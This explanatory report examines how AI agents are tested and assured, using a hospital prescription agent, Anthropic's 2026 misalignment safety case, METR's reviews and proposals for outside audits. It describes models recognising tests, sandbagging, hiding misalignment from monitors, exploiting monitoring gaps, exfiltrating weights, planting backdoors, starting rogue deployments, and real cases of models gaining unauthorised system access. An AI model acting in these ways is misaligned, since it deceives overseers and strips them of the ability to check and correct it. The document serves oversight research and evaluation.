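Attackers choose inputs to make the agent fail, so a random sample doesn't represent their requests. If one wording in a million makes the agent ignore its limits, 30,000 ordinary requests will probably miss it, but an attacker who finds it can use it every time. Red-teaming is a better test for such weaknesses, although a clean result only covers the methods and effort the testers used.

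### Systems that recognise the test

The hospital also needs the agent to behave in the test as it would at work. Suppose the agent recognises 90 percent of the test cases as tests and is unusually careful with them. Only the other 3,000 cases show how it behaves when it doesn't recognise a test, so the bound on its error rate at work rises from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000. Nobody knows the actual percentage for any deployed model.

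In 2025, Joe Needham and colleagues made the first systematic measurement of how well models can tell tests from real use, using 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources. On this benchmark, which Konrad and colleagues cite, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 and people scored 0.92, where 0.5 is chance. The best model scored 0.95 on transcripts of agents at work.

Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) report that last figure in *EvalDetectBench*. They repeated the exercise with newer models and a new set of 746 transcripts. They showed each of 12 models a transcript and asked it questions such as whether somebody was likely to use the output or to score it. They chose up to five questions for each model from a list of 20, because different models respond to different questions. A transcript's rating was the share of answers that called it a test.

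| Company | Oldest model tested | Newest model tested |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 0.76 | 0.89 |
| Google | 0.76 | 0.87 |
| OpenAI | 0.78 | 0.83 |

Four models with published weights scored between 0.78 and 0.81. The newest Anthropic model in the study was Opus 4.6, so current models may well score higher. The scores are not directly comparable with those from 2025, because Gemini 2.5 Pro scored only 0.76 on the new transcripts.

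The score also depends partly on which model wrote the conversation, which has nothing to do with testing. When Li and colleagues had six models judge real conversations written by one another, all six rated those by Claude Opus 4.5 as the most realistic. Differences between the writing models explained about 11 percent of the variation in the ratings, and ideally they would explain none.

Asking a model directly probably overstates how often it would notice a test by itself. Li and colleagues therefore treat their results as an upper bound, but the bound holds only if the models answer honestly, which nobody has checked. Counting how often a model mentions a test unprompted gives a lower bound, because a model can recognise a test without saying so. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) reports that Opus 4.7 did so in roughly 9 percent of transcripts in one of Anthropic's evaluations. For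 the earlier Sonnet 4.5, the share of transcripts with such mentions rose from 20 to 80 percent during training. The range between these bounds is too wide for the hospital to correct its error rate with any confidence.

Neither kind of measurement shows how knowing it is being tested changes a model's behaviour. The model may behave better because someone is watching, or worse because it concludes that nothing in a simulation has real consequences. Experiments that suppress the model's internal signal of being tested examine this more directly, but they have the limitations described earlier. Training can also make test results harder to interpret. *The Evaluation Differential* cites work by OpenAI and Apollo Research in which training against scheming reduced covert behaviour but also made models more aware of their situation. Some of the apparent improvement may therefore have come from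 models recognising the tests.

### Systems that do badly on purpose

A model can also score too low on a test by deliberately underperforming, which is called sandbagging. This matters most when people rely on a model being unable to do something. The hospital might accept an agent partly because it failed to break into the prescribing software in the developer's tests. If the agent held back in those tests, the hospital is less protected than it believes.

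*Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) summarises research showing that leading models can underperform on selected topics when instructed to, while performing normally on the rest, and that some underperform without being told to. *Propensities Please* (2026) describes a test that gives a model a reason to underperform. It learns that any model answering more than ten data-analysis questions correctly will undergo further training to remove its ability to sabotage research. It has already answered ten correctly, so it must do badly on the next one to stay in use.

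Sandbagging is hard to detect because a low score looks the same whether a model can't answer correctly or is deliberately answering wrong. One possible test comes from psychologists who check whether patients are faking memory loss. Someone who knows none of the answers to 100 four-choice questions should get about 25 right by guessing. The chance of guessing ten or fewer correctly is about 1 in 7,000, so a person who scores that low probably knows the answers and is avoiding them.

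This didn't work well on small language models. *Below-Chance Blindness* reports that, when told to underperform, they tended to favour certain answer positions instead of avoiding the right answers. That pattern could be a warning sign, but a follow-up, *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026), cautions that a capable model could imitate both the score and the answer pattern of a model that didn't know the answers. Other researchers have sometimes recovered hidden abilities by adding random noise to a model's internals, but as with other searches of this kind, finding nothing is weak evidence that nothing is hidden. The hospital is safer if its prescribing software would withstand a capable agent than if it relies on the agent being incapable.

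### Shadow trials and staged release

In a shadow trial, the agent receives real requests and decides what it would do, but a pharmacist makes the actual decision. Patients are therefore not exposed to the agent's mistakes, and the agent has fewer clues that it is being tested. Kalra and Paddock describe a similar practice among car developers, in which trained drivers take over when a test car seems about to fail and engineers then work out whether it would have crashed.

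A shadow trial can also be faster. The hospital could run all 400 daily requests through the agent and closely examine only the cases where the agent and the pharmacist disagree. It would have 30,000 comparisons in 75 days, though it would miss any error they both made.

In a shadow trial, the agent's decisions have no effect, so the trial can't show how the agent deals with their consequences, such as a pharmacy querying a renewal. This is a bigger problem for longer tasks, because once the agent's decision differs from the pharmacist's, the real record no longer shows what would have happened next. An agent that can check whether its renewals arrived could discover that they never did and work out that it is in a trial.

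Staged release tests the agent's real actions while limiting how many people a fault can harm. The hospital might plan three stages and let the agent advance only if staff find no harmful errors:

| Renewals a day | Days | Total renewals by the end | Error rate ruled out if all are clean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 60 | 3,000 | Above 1 in 1,000 |
| 100 | 70 | 10,000 | Above about 1 in 3,300 |
| 200 | 100 | 30,000 | Above 1 in 10,000 |

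Each step up means accepting a risk that the evidence hasn't ruled out. When the hospital moves to 100 renewals a day, the error rate could still be almost 1 in 1,000. At that rate, the next 7,000 renewals would include about seven harmful errors. Littlewood and Strigini suggested in 2011 that some systems could face less strict requirements early in their working life. They wanted people to treat this openly as a decision about acceptable risk, instead of overstating the technical evidence to justify it. The table also assumes that harm shows up promptly. If a wrong dose takes four months to damage a patient's kidneys, the hospital could reach the third stage before it learned of an error in the first.

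When a system expands to new places or new kinds of patient, some of the evidence has to be gathered again. In Atlanta, Waymo had enough data after 5.4 million miles to show statistically significant reductions in crashes with injuries and crashes in which airbags deployed (Waymo, 2026). Crashes that cause serious injury or death are much rarer. By June 2026, its cars had driven 8.6 million miles there without one, while average human drivers would have had about two. A driver no safer than average would still have had about a 15 percent chance of having none, so the company depends on evidence from other cities for these crashes.

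### Real transcripts and human baselines

Developers can also build tests from records of real use. They take a recorded conversation, remove the last response and have the new model write its own. The test looks much more like real work than an invented scenario does, and nobody is harmed if the model gets it wrong.

But the rest of the conversation still carries the style of the model that wrote it. Li and colleagues had models rewrite up to the last nine messages, and the original model still affected how realistic the conversation seemed. They recommend using conversations from the same model family as the model being tested. That may be impossible for a developer's first model, and old records of any kind leave out situations that haven't happened yet. When the new model acts differently from the old one, someone also has to invent the result.

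The hospital chose the limit of 1 in 10,000 itself, and it could make testing more manageable by comparing the agent with its pharmacists instead. If they make a harmful error in 1 of every 2,000 renewals, 6,000 cases without a harmful error would be enough to show with 95 percent confidence that the agent does better. Staff could check that many in 60 days.

The hospital would first have to find out how often its pharmacists make errors, and people don't report all of them. US road safety officials estimate that 32 percent of crashes with injuries are not reported to the police, and Waymo adjusts its human benchmark for this. Instead of relying on reports, the hospital could have a second pharmacist review a sample of decisions by the agent and by other pharmacists, without knowing which are the agent's.

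The hospital also has to choose which people to compare the agent with. Waymo mainly compares its cars with all human drivers, including drunk and distracted ones, although in other research it has used an alert, sober driver as the benchmark. A pharmacist who has 15 seconds for each renewal is much easier to beat than one who has 90.

A system's advantage over humans can also vary by type of case. Waymo's cars had 96 percent fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections than the human benchmark, but only 48 percent fewer rear-end crashes. An agent might likewise make fewer errors than pharmacists overall and still do worse with one group of patients, so the hospital should decide before the trial which groups to examine separately and include enough cases from each.

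## Writing and judging a safety case

The hospital now has a shadow trial, a set of planted errors and software limits on what its agent can do. Each is evidence about one part of the prescription system, so someone still has to write a safety case, which argues that together they show the system is safe enough to use. A reviewer who took no part in the trial can then find the exact step they disagree with.

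### Claims, arguments and evidence

The author of a safety case starts with one main claim and divides it into smaller ones until each is narrow enough to support with evidence. The hospital's main claim might be that its agent, renewing up to 50 prescriptions a day for the 12 listed drugs, will send patients fewer than 1 harmful renewal in 10,000. The case could look like this:

| Supporting claim | Evidence | Why the evidence supports the claim |
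|---|---|---|
| The agent makes a harmful error in fewer than 1 case in 1,000 | 3,000 shadow-trial cases without one | Future requests will resemble those in the trial, and the model will stay the same |
| Separate software stops at least nine in ten of those errors | It stopped 285 of 300 planted errors | The agent's real errors will resemble the planted ones |
| The agent cannot renew any other drug | The prescribing software rejected every test request | The agent has no other way to issue a prescription |
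| Staff can stop the agent before a fault harms many patients | In drills, they cut off its access within ten minutes | Staff will notice the fault in the first place |

Reviewers should usually spend most of their time on the last column, which contains the argument. The main claim could be false even if every piece of evidence in the table is accurate. For example, the first two rows together give the limit of 1 in 10,000 only if the software is as good at stopping the agent's real errors as it is at stopping the planted ones. If the agent mostly goes wrong by ignoring messages from patients, the software may stop none of its errors.

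### Who has to prove what

British nuclear regulators were among the first to use safety cases. The practice spread after July 1988, when explosions and fire destroyed the Piper Alpha oil platform in the North Sea and killed 167 people. Lord Cullen, the judge who led the public inquiry, recommended in 1990 that the operator of every offshore installation submit a safety case to the regulator, and Britain made this law in 1992.

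Until then, offshore operators had mostly followed detailed rules, and inspectors had looked for breaches. An operator could obey every rule and still run a dangerous platform if no rule covered the danger. Under the new system, operators had to identify the major hazards themselves and show that they controlled them. The regulator could now object without first proving that a platform was unsafe.

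Who bears the burden of proof matters most when nobody knows whether a system is safe. That uncertainty favours deployment if the regulator has to prove danger, but counts against it if the developer has to prove safety. Putting the burden on the developer suits AI better, because the developer has most of the information and regulators can't write detailed rules for faults that nobody understands yet.

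A voluntary safety case shifts the burden only partly. Anthropic produces its risk reports under its own Responsible Scaling Policy, so the company both makes the argument and decides whether it is good enough.

### Anthropic's case of August 2026

The section "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) is one of the most detailed public safety cases for an AI system. It mainly covers two models as of 15 July 2026: Claude Mythos 5 and "Model 2", an unreleased model for internal use that was slightly more capable overall.

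Anthropic's safety case considers only catastrophic harm caused by a model misusing its access to an organisation's systems or decisions. It doesn't cover honest mistakes or careless code, so a hospital can't cite it as evidence that Mythos 5 will get doses right.

Anthropic lists eight pathways to catastrophe:

1. The model deliberately does mediocre work across a wide range of safety research.
2. It sabotages particular pieces of safety research.
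3. It hides backdoors in code to help future misaligned models.
4. It poisons the training data of future models.
5. It copies its own weights out of the company and operates independently.
6. It keeps an unauthorised copy of itself running on the company's own computers.
7. It undermines research at other large AI developers.
8. It undermines decisions in major governments.

Most of these begin inside Anthropic, where the model helps to write code and build its successors.

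The writer Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, quotes Anthropic's definitions and goes through its argument claim by claim. Anthropic defines a specific computation as misaligned if it could plausibly influence the output and a reasonable person who fully understood it would find it unethical, illegal, clearly objectionable or contrary to the model's constitution (the document that sets out how Claude should behave). The computation need not be observable, so a model can be misaligned while everything it writes looks harmless.

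Risk is then the total expected catastrophic harm from misaligned computations that nothing prevents. Anthropic sets aside pathways missing from its list and misalignment that someone engineers on purpose, and deals with each in a separate claim. It divides the remaining "covered risk" into three parts:

covered risk = risk from known misalignment + risk from unknown severe pervasive misalignment + risk from unknown severe context-dependent misalignment

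Misalignment is "known" if Anthropic has reason to think it exists, and "severe" if it could contribute to one of the eight pathways. Pervasive misalignment appears across a broad range of inputs, so it should show up in training or testing. Context-dependent misalignment appears only in circumstances narrow enough for testing to miss. Anthropic breaks each part of the risk into the same factors:

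risk = probability of occurrence × expected harm given occurrence × fraction of harm unmitigated

Both equations are true by definition, so people can only disagree about the size of the factors. Anthropic mostly describes those sizes in words. For example, it has already seen known misalignment, so the probability is high, and the risk is low only if the harm is small or something prevents it.

Eight claims support the ratings. The last column below works out what would happen to each one if the first were false.

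| Claim | What Anthropic claims | If Claim 1 is false |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities | – |
| 2 | Expected harm from known misalignment is low | Weaker, because the misbehaviour staff have seen may be only what the model failed to hide |
| 3 | Unknown severe pervasive misalignment is very unlikely | Loses most of its support, because earlier models and tests could look clean either way |
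| 4 | Expected harm from unknown severe context-dependent misalignment is low | Weaker, although a model would still need the skill to carry out a complicated attack |
| 5 | Catastrophic harm from known and unknown context-dependent misalignment is likely to be mitigated | Much weaker, because monitors might miss every attempt |
| 6 | Catastrophic harm from unknown pervasive misalignment is somewhat likely to be mitigated | Loses most of its support, for the same reason |
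| 7 | The list of pathways is sufficient | Mostly unaffected |
| 8 | Risk from deliberately engineered misalignment is low | Weaker, because it depends partly on monitoring |

### How much depends on Claim 1

Anthropic uses "covert capabilities" to mean a model's ability to deliberately undermine the oversight that staff use to evaluate and control it. If models lack this ability (Claim 1), a clean record is good evidence that there is little misalignment, because staff would have detected a misaligned model. The same record is weak evidence if Claim 1 has not been established.

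The evidence for Claim 1 is that models do badly when testers ask them to reason without writing the reasoning down, keep something out of their chain of thought, disguise an action, or misbehave only at chosen moments. But a model with strong covert capabilities could also deliberately do badly on these tests. Mowshowitz acknowledges that interpretability evidence gives some reassurance about this. Anthropic lists the possibility of stronger covert capabilities as the first limitation of its case, and says that many of the other claims would fail if Claim 1 did.

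Some invented numbers show how much this could matter. Suppose the chance that a model is severely misaligned is 10 percent before any search, and the searches then find nothing. If the model can't hide misalignment, searches miss it 5 percent of the time and later safeguards fail to stop the harm 10 percent of the time. If it can hide misalignment, searches miss it 95 percent of the time and safeguards fail 90 percent of the time.

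A reviewer who is certain that the model can't hide should put the chance of severe misalignment that nobody stops at about 0.055 percent, while one who is 90 percent sure should put it at about 1 percent, or 18 times higher. About 95 percent of the second reviewer's estimate comes from the 10 percent chance that Claim 1 is wrong.

The second reviewer would also be wrong to average each factor separately and multiply the averages. That gives 0.28 percent, less than a third of the correct figure, because the searches and the safeguards tend to fail together. Mowshowitz makes a similar objection to Claim 6, arguing that if pervasive misalignment exists, Anthropic has already failed to detect it and so is unlikely to have mitigated it.

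### Whether Anthropic would notice

Part of Claim 5 is a four-step argument. A model would probably have to make several attempts to cause serious harm, many of those attempts would be visible to monitors, a monitor would catch at least one, and staff would then respond.

In the most common software for running agents inside Anthropic, a monitoring model reads every response that includes extended reasoning from most internal users. Elsewhere, it reads about 5 percent of responses that include extended reasoning and show signs of tool use. If a model made ten attempts at misbehaviour there, the chance that the monitor would read at least one is about 40 percent, and it would still have to detect the misbehaviour. A second filter cuts false alarms by a factor of about 185, but in two of Anthropic's tests it also discarded most of the real ones. Staff read around 50 of the remaining transcripts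 a week.

The calculation assumes that the model doesn't know where the monitors are. Anthropic concedes that a sufficiently aware model could in principle predict some of the gaps in monitoring. If it acted only in those gaps, further attempts would not make detection more likely.

Events in 2026 gave a rough indication of how reliably Anthropic notices problems in its own logs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems during security tests. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Anthropic disclosed three cases on 30 July after searching about 141,000 transcripts. In August, while gathering transcripts for an outside reviewer, it found a batch that the search had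 missed. That batch contained the fourth case, which dated from January and involved an early version of Opus 4.6.

A later search of about 481 million transcripts found nothing else as serious, which is reassuring. But the January case had gone unnoticed for about seven months. Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic began looking only after an incident at OpenAI. Even when a model isn't hiding anything, a lack of known incidents may mean that nobody has searched the right logs.

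### From "very low" to "low"

In February 2026, Anthropic rated the risk from misalignment "very low". In April, after Mythos Preview, it still called the risk "very low, but higher than for previous models". In August it rated the risk "low", according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

Anthropic gave the recent security incidents as a reason for the change, but also wrote that its arguments "likely still support" a rating of "very low". Mowshowitz disagrees, partly because the total risk can't be smaller than any of its parts. Claim 8 rates the risk from engineered misalignment as "low", so the overall risk is at least "low", however strong the other seven claims are.

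Anthropic doesn't appear to define the ratings strictly either. A reader can tell that the company has become less confident, but not whether "low" means twice the risk of "very low" or 50 times as much.

### How the argument changed, and what METR made of it

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed this case and two earlier ones. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) wrote the first, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, as practice for later obligations under the company's policy. Anthropic followed it in early 2026 with a report on Claude Opus 4.6.

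| | Pilot, October 2025 | Opus 4.6, early 2026 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pathways | Nine | Eight | Eight |
| Main reasons for confidence | The models are unreliable on complex tasks and can't reliably hide their reasoning | Tests found no dangerous goals, and the model is very unlikely to be able to hide them | The models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities |
| Anthropic's rating | Very low, but not fully negligible | Very low, but not negligible | Low |
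| METR's access | Unredacted report, internal documents and staff interviews | Unredacted report and answers to more than two dozen questions | Anthropic's internal report only |

In 2025, Anthropic could argue that its models weren't capable enough to be very dangerous. Opus 4 often made clear errors on tasks that took more than tens of minutes. That argument gets weaker as models become more capable, and by August the safety case depended much more on whether models could misbehave without anyone noticing.

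In its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR agreed that the risk was very low. Its main objection was that Opus 4 might do simple misaligned reasoning "instinctually", without writing it in its chain of thought, and that the tests might not reveal this.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) again accepted the overall conclusion, but answered "Uncertain" to the claim that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals. The reviewers thought the model could recognise many of the artificial test scenarios. They also found very little evidence about the upper limit of its abilities, because Anthropic relied mainly on a small survey of its own staff.

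That review shows why reviewers need to ask questions. Anthropic had reported that Opus 4.6 was much better than earlier models at completing suspicious side tasks without attracting attention. When METR asked about this, the company said the experiment had methodological problems and the model was probably worse at this than reported. METR became slightly less worried about the model, but slightly more worried that other experiments in the report had undetected errors.

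METR also wrote that it would have been less confident if Opus 4.6 had not already been in public use for weeks "without major incidents". Nobody then knew about the January case, which shows how a reviewer can rely on a clean record that is incomplete. The case doesn't contradict what METR wrote, because it happened in a test of an early version.

METR had the least access to the case with the highest risk rating. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, call their October review "relatively lightweight" and say they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could redact the review or veto its publication, but it redacted nothing. METR says it made only minor changes and kept all its conclusions. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, says METR questioned the methodology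 but affirmed that the risk is low.

That agreement is weaker evidence than METR's agreement in 2025. Reviewers who see only the finished argument can find gaps in its logic, but they can't check whether the experiments worked or whether the logs contain something the authors missed. Anthropic has since announced broader access for outside evaluators. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) drew on extensive non-public data about a different danger, AI that speeds up AI research. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from this danger was also low, but thought the models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

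### The risk of confirmation bias

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, has argued that safety cases encourage confirmation bias. People whose job is to show that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is and to explain away contrary evidence. Leveson thinks engineers should instead try to show that a system is unsafe.

The best-known example is the Nimrod, a British military aircraft. In 2006, one caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. The Nimrod already had a safety case, but an official review by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave found in 2009 that it had missed the danger. The review also found that the people who prepared the case had assumed an aircraft with a 30-year record was safe, and so had treated the work as paperwork.

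Defenders reply that people who follow checklists or run tests are biased too, and that a written argument at least gives critics something to challenge. The pilot report supports them to some extent. *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case* describes how a separate team at Anthropic checked the facts and wrote its own critique, while METR, which had no financial relationship with the company, did the same as an outside reviewer. An earlier version of METR's review listed 17 minor and 6 significant issues. After Anthropic revised the report, the published review listed 9 minor and 3 significant ones.

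But both sets of reviewers disputed details and accepted the conclusion. They may have been right, since nothing catastrophic has happened. They may also have been working within the authors' structure, using their list of dangers and their division of the risk. Mowshowitz complains that Anthropic several times concedes a version of an objection and then leaves its conclusion unchanged, which is how confirmation bias would look from outside. The August report also includes a review by Claude, which raised some of the same concerns as Mowshowitz but is hardly an independent opinion on whether Claude models hide things.

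A stronger remedy is to have a second team write the opposing case from the same evidence, and to give both cases to whoever decides. For the hospital, this could be as simple as asking a pharmacist who dislikes the project to write two pages on how the agent is most likely to hurt someone.

### Signs of a weak case

A reader with limited time can learn a lot about a safety case by looking for a few common faults.

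- **The scope is vague.** The case should name the version of the model, the tools it can use, who will use it and how many cases it will handle. "Our assistant is safe for clinical use" covers everything from booking appointments to prescribing opioids.
- **Several claims depend on one assumption.** Cross out each assumption in turn and count the claims that survive. If four claims depend on the same monitor, the case has one piece of evidence where it appears to have four.
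- **Nothing would overturn it.** In 2025, METR asked Anthropic to spell out which evidence was critical enough to change the conclusion. In 2026, it noted that Anthropic still hadn't given even a rough idea of how much misbehaviour would point to dangerous goals. The hospital could state that a single harmful error in the first 3,000 live renewals, or any change of model, cancels its main claim.
- **The evidence comes from a different version.** Before Anthropic deploys a model internally, its review relies mostly or entirely on tests of earlier versions. That may be unavoidable, but the authors should explain why the results carry over.
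- **The authors chose the dangers and the defences together.** Mowshowitz argues that having an answer to eight listed dangers says little about a ninth. A better test is to ask outsiders for dangers the authors haven't seen, and check how many the existing safeguards would stop.

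## Independent audits and the access they need

A reviewer who has only a safety case can find weak steps in its argument but has to trust the evidence. If a developer reports 300 test cases without a serious error, the error rate is probably below 1 in 100, by the rule of three. But a hospital reading that report doesn't know how many times the developer ran the test. A model with an error rate of 1 in 100 has about a 5 percent chance of passing all 300 cases, so a developer that runs ten such tests and publishes only the best result has about a 40 percent chance of being able to report no errors. Only someone who sees the full record of test runs, which the developer holds, can check whether the result was selected this way.

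### What an outsider can settle

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes giving outside auditors deep, secure access to non-public information at the companies that build the most capable models. The auditors would verify each company's claims, for instance by confirming that the version it tested is the version it sells, that the safeguards it describes are switched on, and that it hasn't left out bad results. They would also judge the company's practices against its own policies, the law and industry best practice, since a company's report can be entirely true and still describe tests that were too easy.

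An auditor can read confidential material and publish a conclusion that others can rely on, as accountants do with company finances. Publishing everything would not remove the need for auditors, because some details would help attackers or competitors, and most readers couldn't interpret the rest.

Brundage and colleagues want audits to cover the whole company, because examining only a finished model can miss risks that arise elsewhere. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) similarly argues that testing the final version of a model, as outsiders usually do, could not have caught the incident involving OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face, because it arose much earlier in development. Some risks also depend on people and procedures, for example on whether the company's monitors cover every internal use and what staff do after an alert.

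### Four levels of assurance

"Independently audited" can mean anything from a week of reading documents to months of work inside a company. Brundage and colleagues therefore define four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show how much confidence an audit justifies.

| Level | What the auditor does | What a reader can conclude | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Examines mainly one system, relying heavily on information from the company | The system has the stated properties if that information is accurate | The best current practice, recommended for all frontier developers |
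| AAL-2 | Sees more non-public information, relies less on the company's word and assesses risks across the company | The conclusions cover how the company works, although some trust is still necessary | A near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
| AAL-3 | Takes fewer assumptions for granted and covers the full range of relevant systems, processes and risks | Little depends on the company's word | Not yet feasible |
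| AAL-4 | Checks enough independently to detect deliberate deception | The company has not misled the auditor about anything important | Not yet feasible |

Suppose a developer claims to monitor every agent it runs internally. At the lowest level, an auditor might read the monitoring policy and logs the developer selected. At the next level, the auditor might choose which logs to see and interview the staff who respond to alerts. To rule out deception, the auditor would have to establish that no logs are missing and that the developer isn't running agents on computers it hasn't mentioned, which nobody yet has a practical way to do.

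A developer trying to deceive its auditors could therefore pass any audit available today. Audits protect better against optimism, careless experiments and selective reporting. These problems are probably much more common than fraud, so audits are still worth doing.

Audit results also go out of date quickly. Brundage and colleagues want each finding to state the conditions under which it holds, and to lapse automatically when one of them changes. A hospital with an audit of one model version could then see that it no longer applies after an update. Brundage and colleagues also suggest occasional deep reviews of things that change slowly, such as a company's safety culture, reviews after major releases or incidents, and automated checks on things that change daily.

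Staff of organisations that assess AI companies, including METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, helped write the paper, and these organisations could benefit from a rule requiring audits. But the paper also recommends that auditors be audited too, which self-interest does not obviously explain.

### Black-box, grey-box and white-box access

Developers that sign the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice are expected to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access to models, information and time. The Code describes this access as "best practice", "the state of the art" or "other more innovative processes", but doesn't define these phrases in practical terms. In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026), Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues propose an access level to match each phrase. The matches are their own interpretation, and they expect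 the standards to change.

| Access level | What evaluators can do with the model | Questions this helps answer | When it might be suitable |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1: black-box, minimal information | Send inputs and read outputs, sometimes with the chain of thought | Can testers get the model to do something dangerous? Do the filters stop it? | A minor update or a low-risk model |
| AL2: grey-box, substantial information | Also see some internal quantities, such as the probability of each possible next word | How likely is a dangerous answer that rarely appears? What did the developer's tests miss? | A significant jump in capability |
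| AL3: white-box, comprehensive information | Also examine all the activations and retrain the model | Is the model hiding an ability? Does it recognise tests without saying so? | A step change in capability, or a release that depends on the result |

Access levels and assurance levels measure different things. An auditor could have white-box access to a model and still provide little assurance about the company if the company chose which model to hand over and withheld its incident logs.

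Grey-box access can save a lot of testing. If a model has a 1 in 10,000 chance of recommending a lethal dose in reply to a particular question, an auditor who asks the question 1,000 times has only about a 10 percent chance of seeing that answer at all. With grey-box access, the auditor can see the model's probabilities and calculate the chance directly by multiplying the probabilities of the words in the answer. This works only for answers the auditor has thought to check, and a model can phrase the same bad advice in many ways.

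White-box access is useful even though interpretability is immature, because some of the most valuable techniques don't require understanding what the activations mean. Auditors can compute gradients, which measure how a small change to an input or a weight would change the output, and use them to search automatically for inputs that defeat the model's safeguards. They can also alter the activations to see whether the model stops refusing a request. Charnock and colleagues cite research in which red-teaming was more robust with access to a model's internal state than with prompts alone.

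Auditors can use retraining to check whether a model is sandbagging, without interpreting its internal workings. If the model fails a hacking test, they can train it briefly on a few solved examples and test it again. A large improvement after very little training suggests that the model already had the ability and wasn't using it. The result is harder to interpret if the training was long enough to teach the model something new.

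An auditor with white-box access can also check the developer's own interpretability work. The auditor could, for example, repeat an experiment that suppresses the model's internal signal that it is being tested, or plant a hidden aim in a copy of the model and see whether the developer's tools find it. Such checks would begin to supply the missing detection rates.

The evaluators also need enough time. Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute each had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, while Charnock and colleagues propose a scheme whose longest evaluation period is more than 20 working days. In a few days, evaluators can run tests they have already built, but they have little chance to investigate a strange result. Such investigations are often how they would find something the developer missed.

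Wider access brings security risks. An evaluator could misuse a version of the model that never refuses requests, and even the probabilities a model assigns to words can reveal its size and design. Attackers might also target the evaluators. METR's *Updates* page describes two security incidents in 2026, one of which involved a stolen key for accessing public models, although METR believes neither exposed sensitive information. Charnock and colleagues think companies can manage most of these risks with measures that other industries already use, including on-site reading rooms, temporary accounts and records of everything an evaluator opens. These measures take up staff time that a company could otherwise spend on releasing a model.

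### METR's assessment of four companies

METR tried assessing companies instead of individual models in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including raw chains of thought. They also shared non-public information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored AI inside the company, and how fast capabilities were improving.

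METR wanted to know whether AI agents inside the companies could start a "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents that runs without any person's knowledge or permission. It combined its own tests with the companies' information and published research, and organised the evidence as a detective might:

- **Means:** what harmful actions the agents were able to take.
- **Motive:** whether they might attempt them.
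- **Opportunity:** whether an attempt could succeed despite the company's safeguards.

METR concluded that the agents plausibly had all three for a small rogue deployment, but that they lacked the means to make one highly robust against the companies' security and monitoring. It expected this to change substantially within months. METR staff have also stress-tested monitoring systems at Anthropic and OpenAI and found new weaknesses at both.

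No single one of these companies could have given readers this picture in a report of its own. Each knows about its own agents and has a reason to describe them as under control. METR also wrote the public report without needing the companies' approval, which it called a meaningful improvement on some earlier agreements.

The terms still favoured the companies. A company could withdraw at any time before approving the use of its information, and METR would not disclose the withdrawal. Readers therefore can't tell whether another company withdrew after an unwelcome finding. Companies could also have their information removed or anonymised, and METR mentioned this only when it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk.

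METR needs good relationships with the companies to do its work, and it is unusually open about how this affected some of its judgments. It left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant, and it tried not to invite comparisons between companies. METR stands by its conclusions, and leaving out weak claims is reasonable. But a hospital choosing between two suppliers would want the kind of comparison METR tried to avoid.

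### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

In September 2026, Amodei promised to give outside evaluators ongoing access to Anthropic similar to an employee's. The following month, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had started to receive this access. The team's six members work in Anthropic's offices with company equipment and can use its internal tools.

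The October review by Jurkovic and colleagues still fell under the older terms, which gave Anthropic a veto. Under the new arrangement, METR can publish its conclusions without a veto, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic can still require METR to redact some sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

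The difference that access makes became clearer on 5 November, when METR published an estimate of how much faster Anthropic was improving its models. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes how METR produced it. The equivalent of two and a half full-time staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, holding about 15 interviews and examining internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI.

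METR's best guess was that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times as fast. The ratio was 1.9 on Anthropic's version of a standard capabilities index, but fell to 1.4 when METR included other developers' models. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores might have been too low, or that its models might be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors'. METR guessed that AI itself caused perhaps 80 percent of the current acceleration.

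Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The company said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR could share its highest-level conclusions about risk. Under the risk assessment approach it set out in October, METR could also disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether METR's findings depended on that material. METR published a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss.

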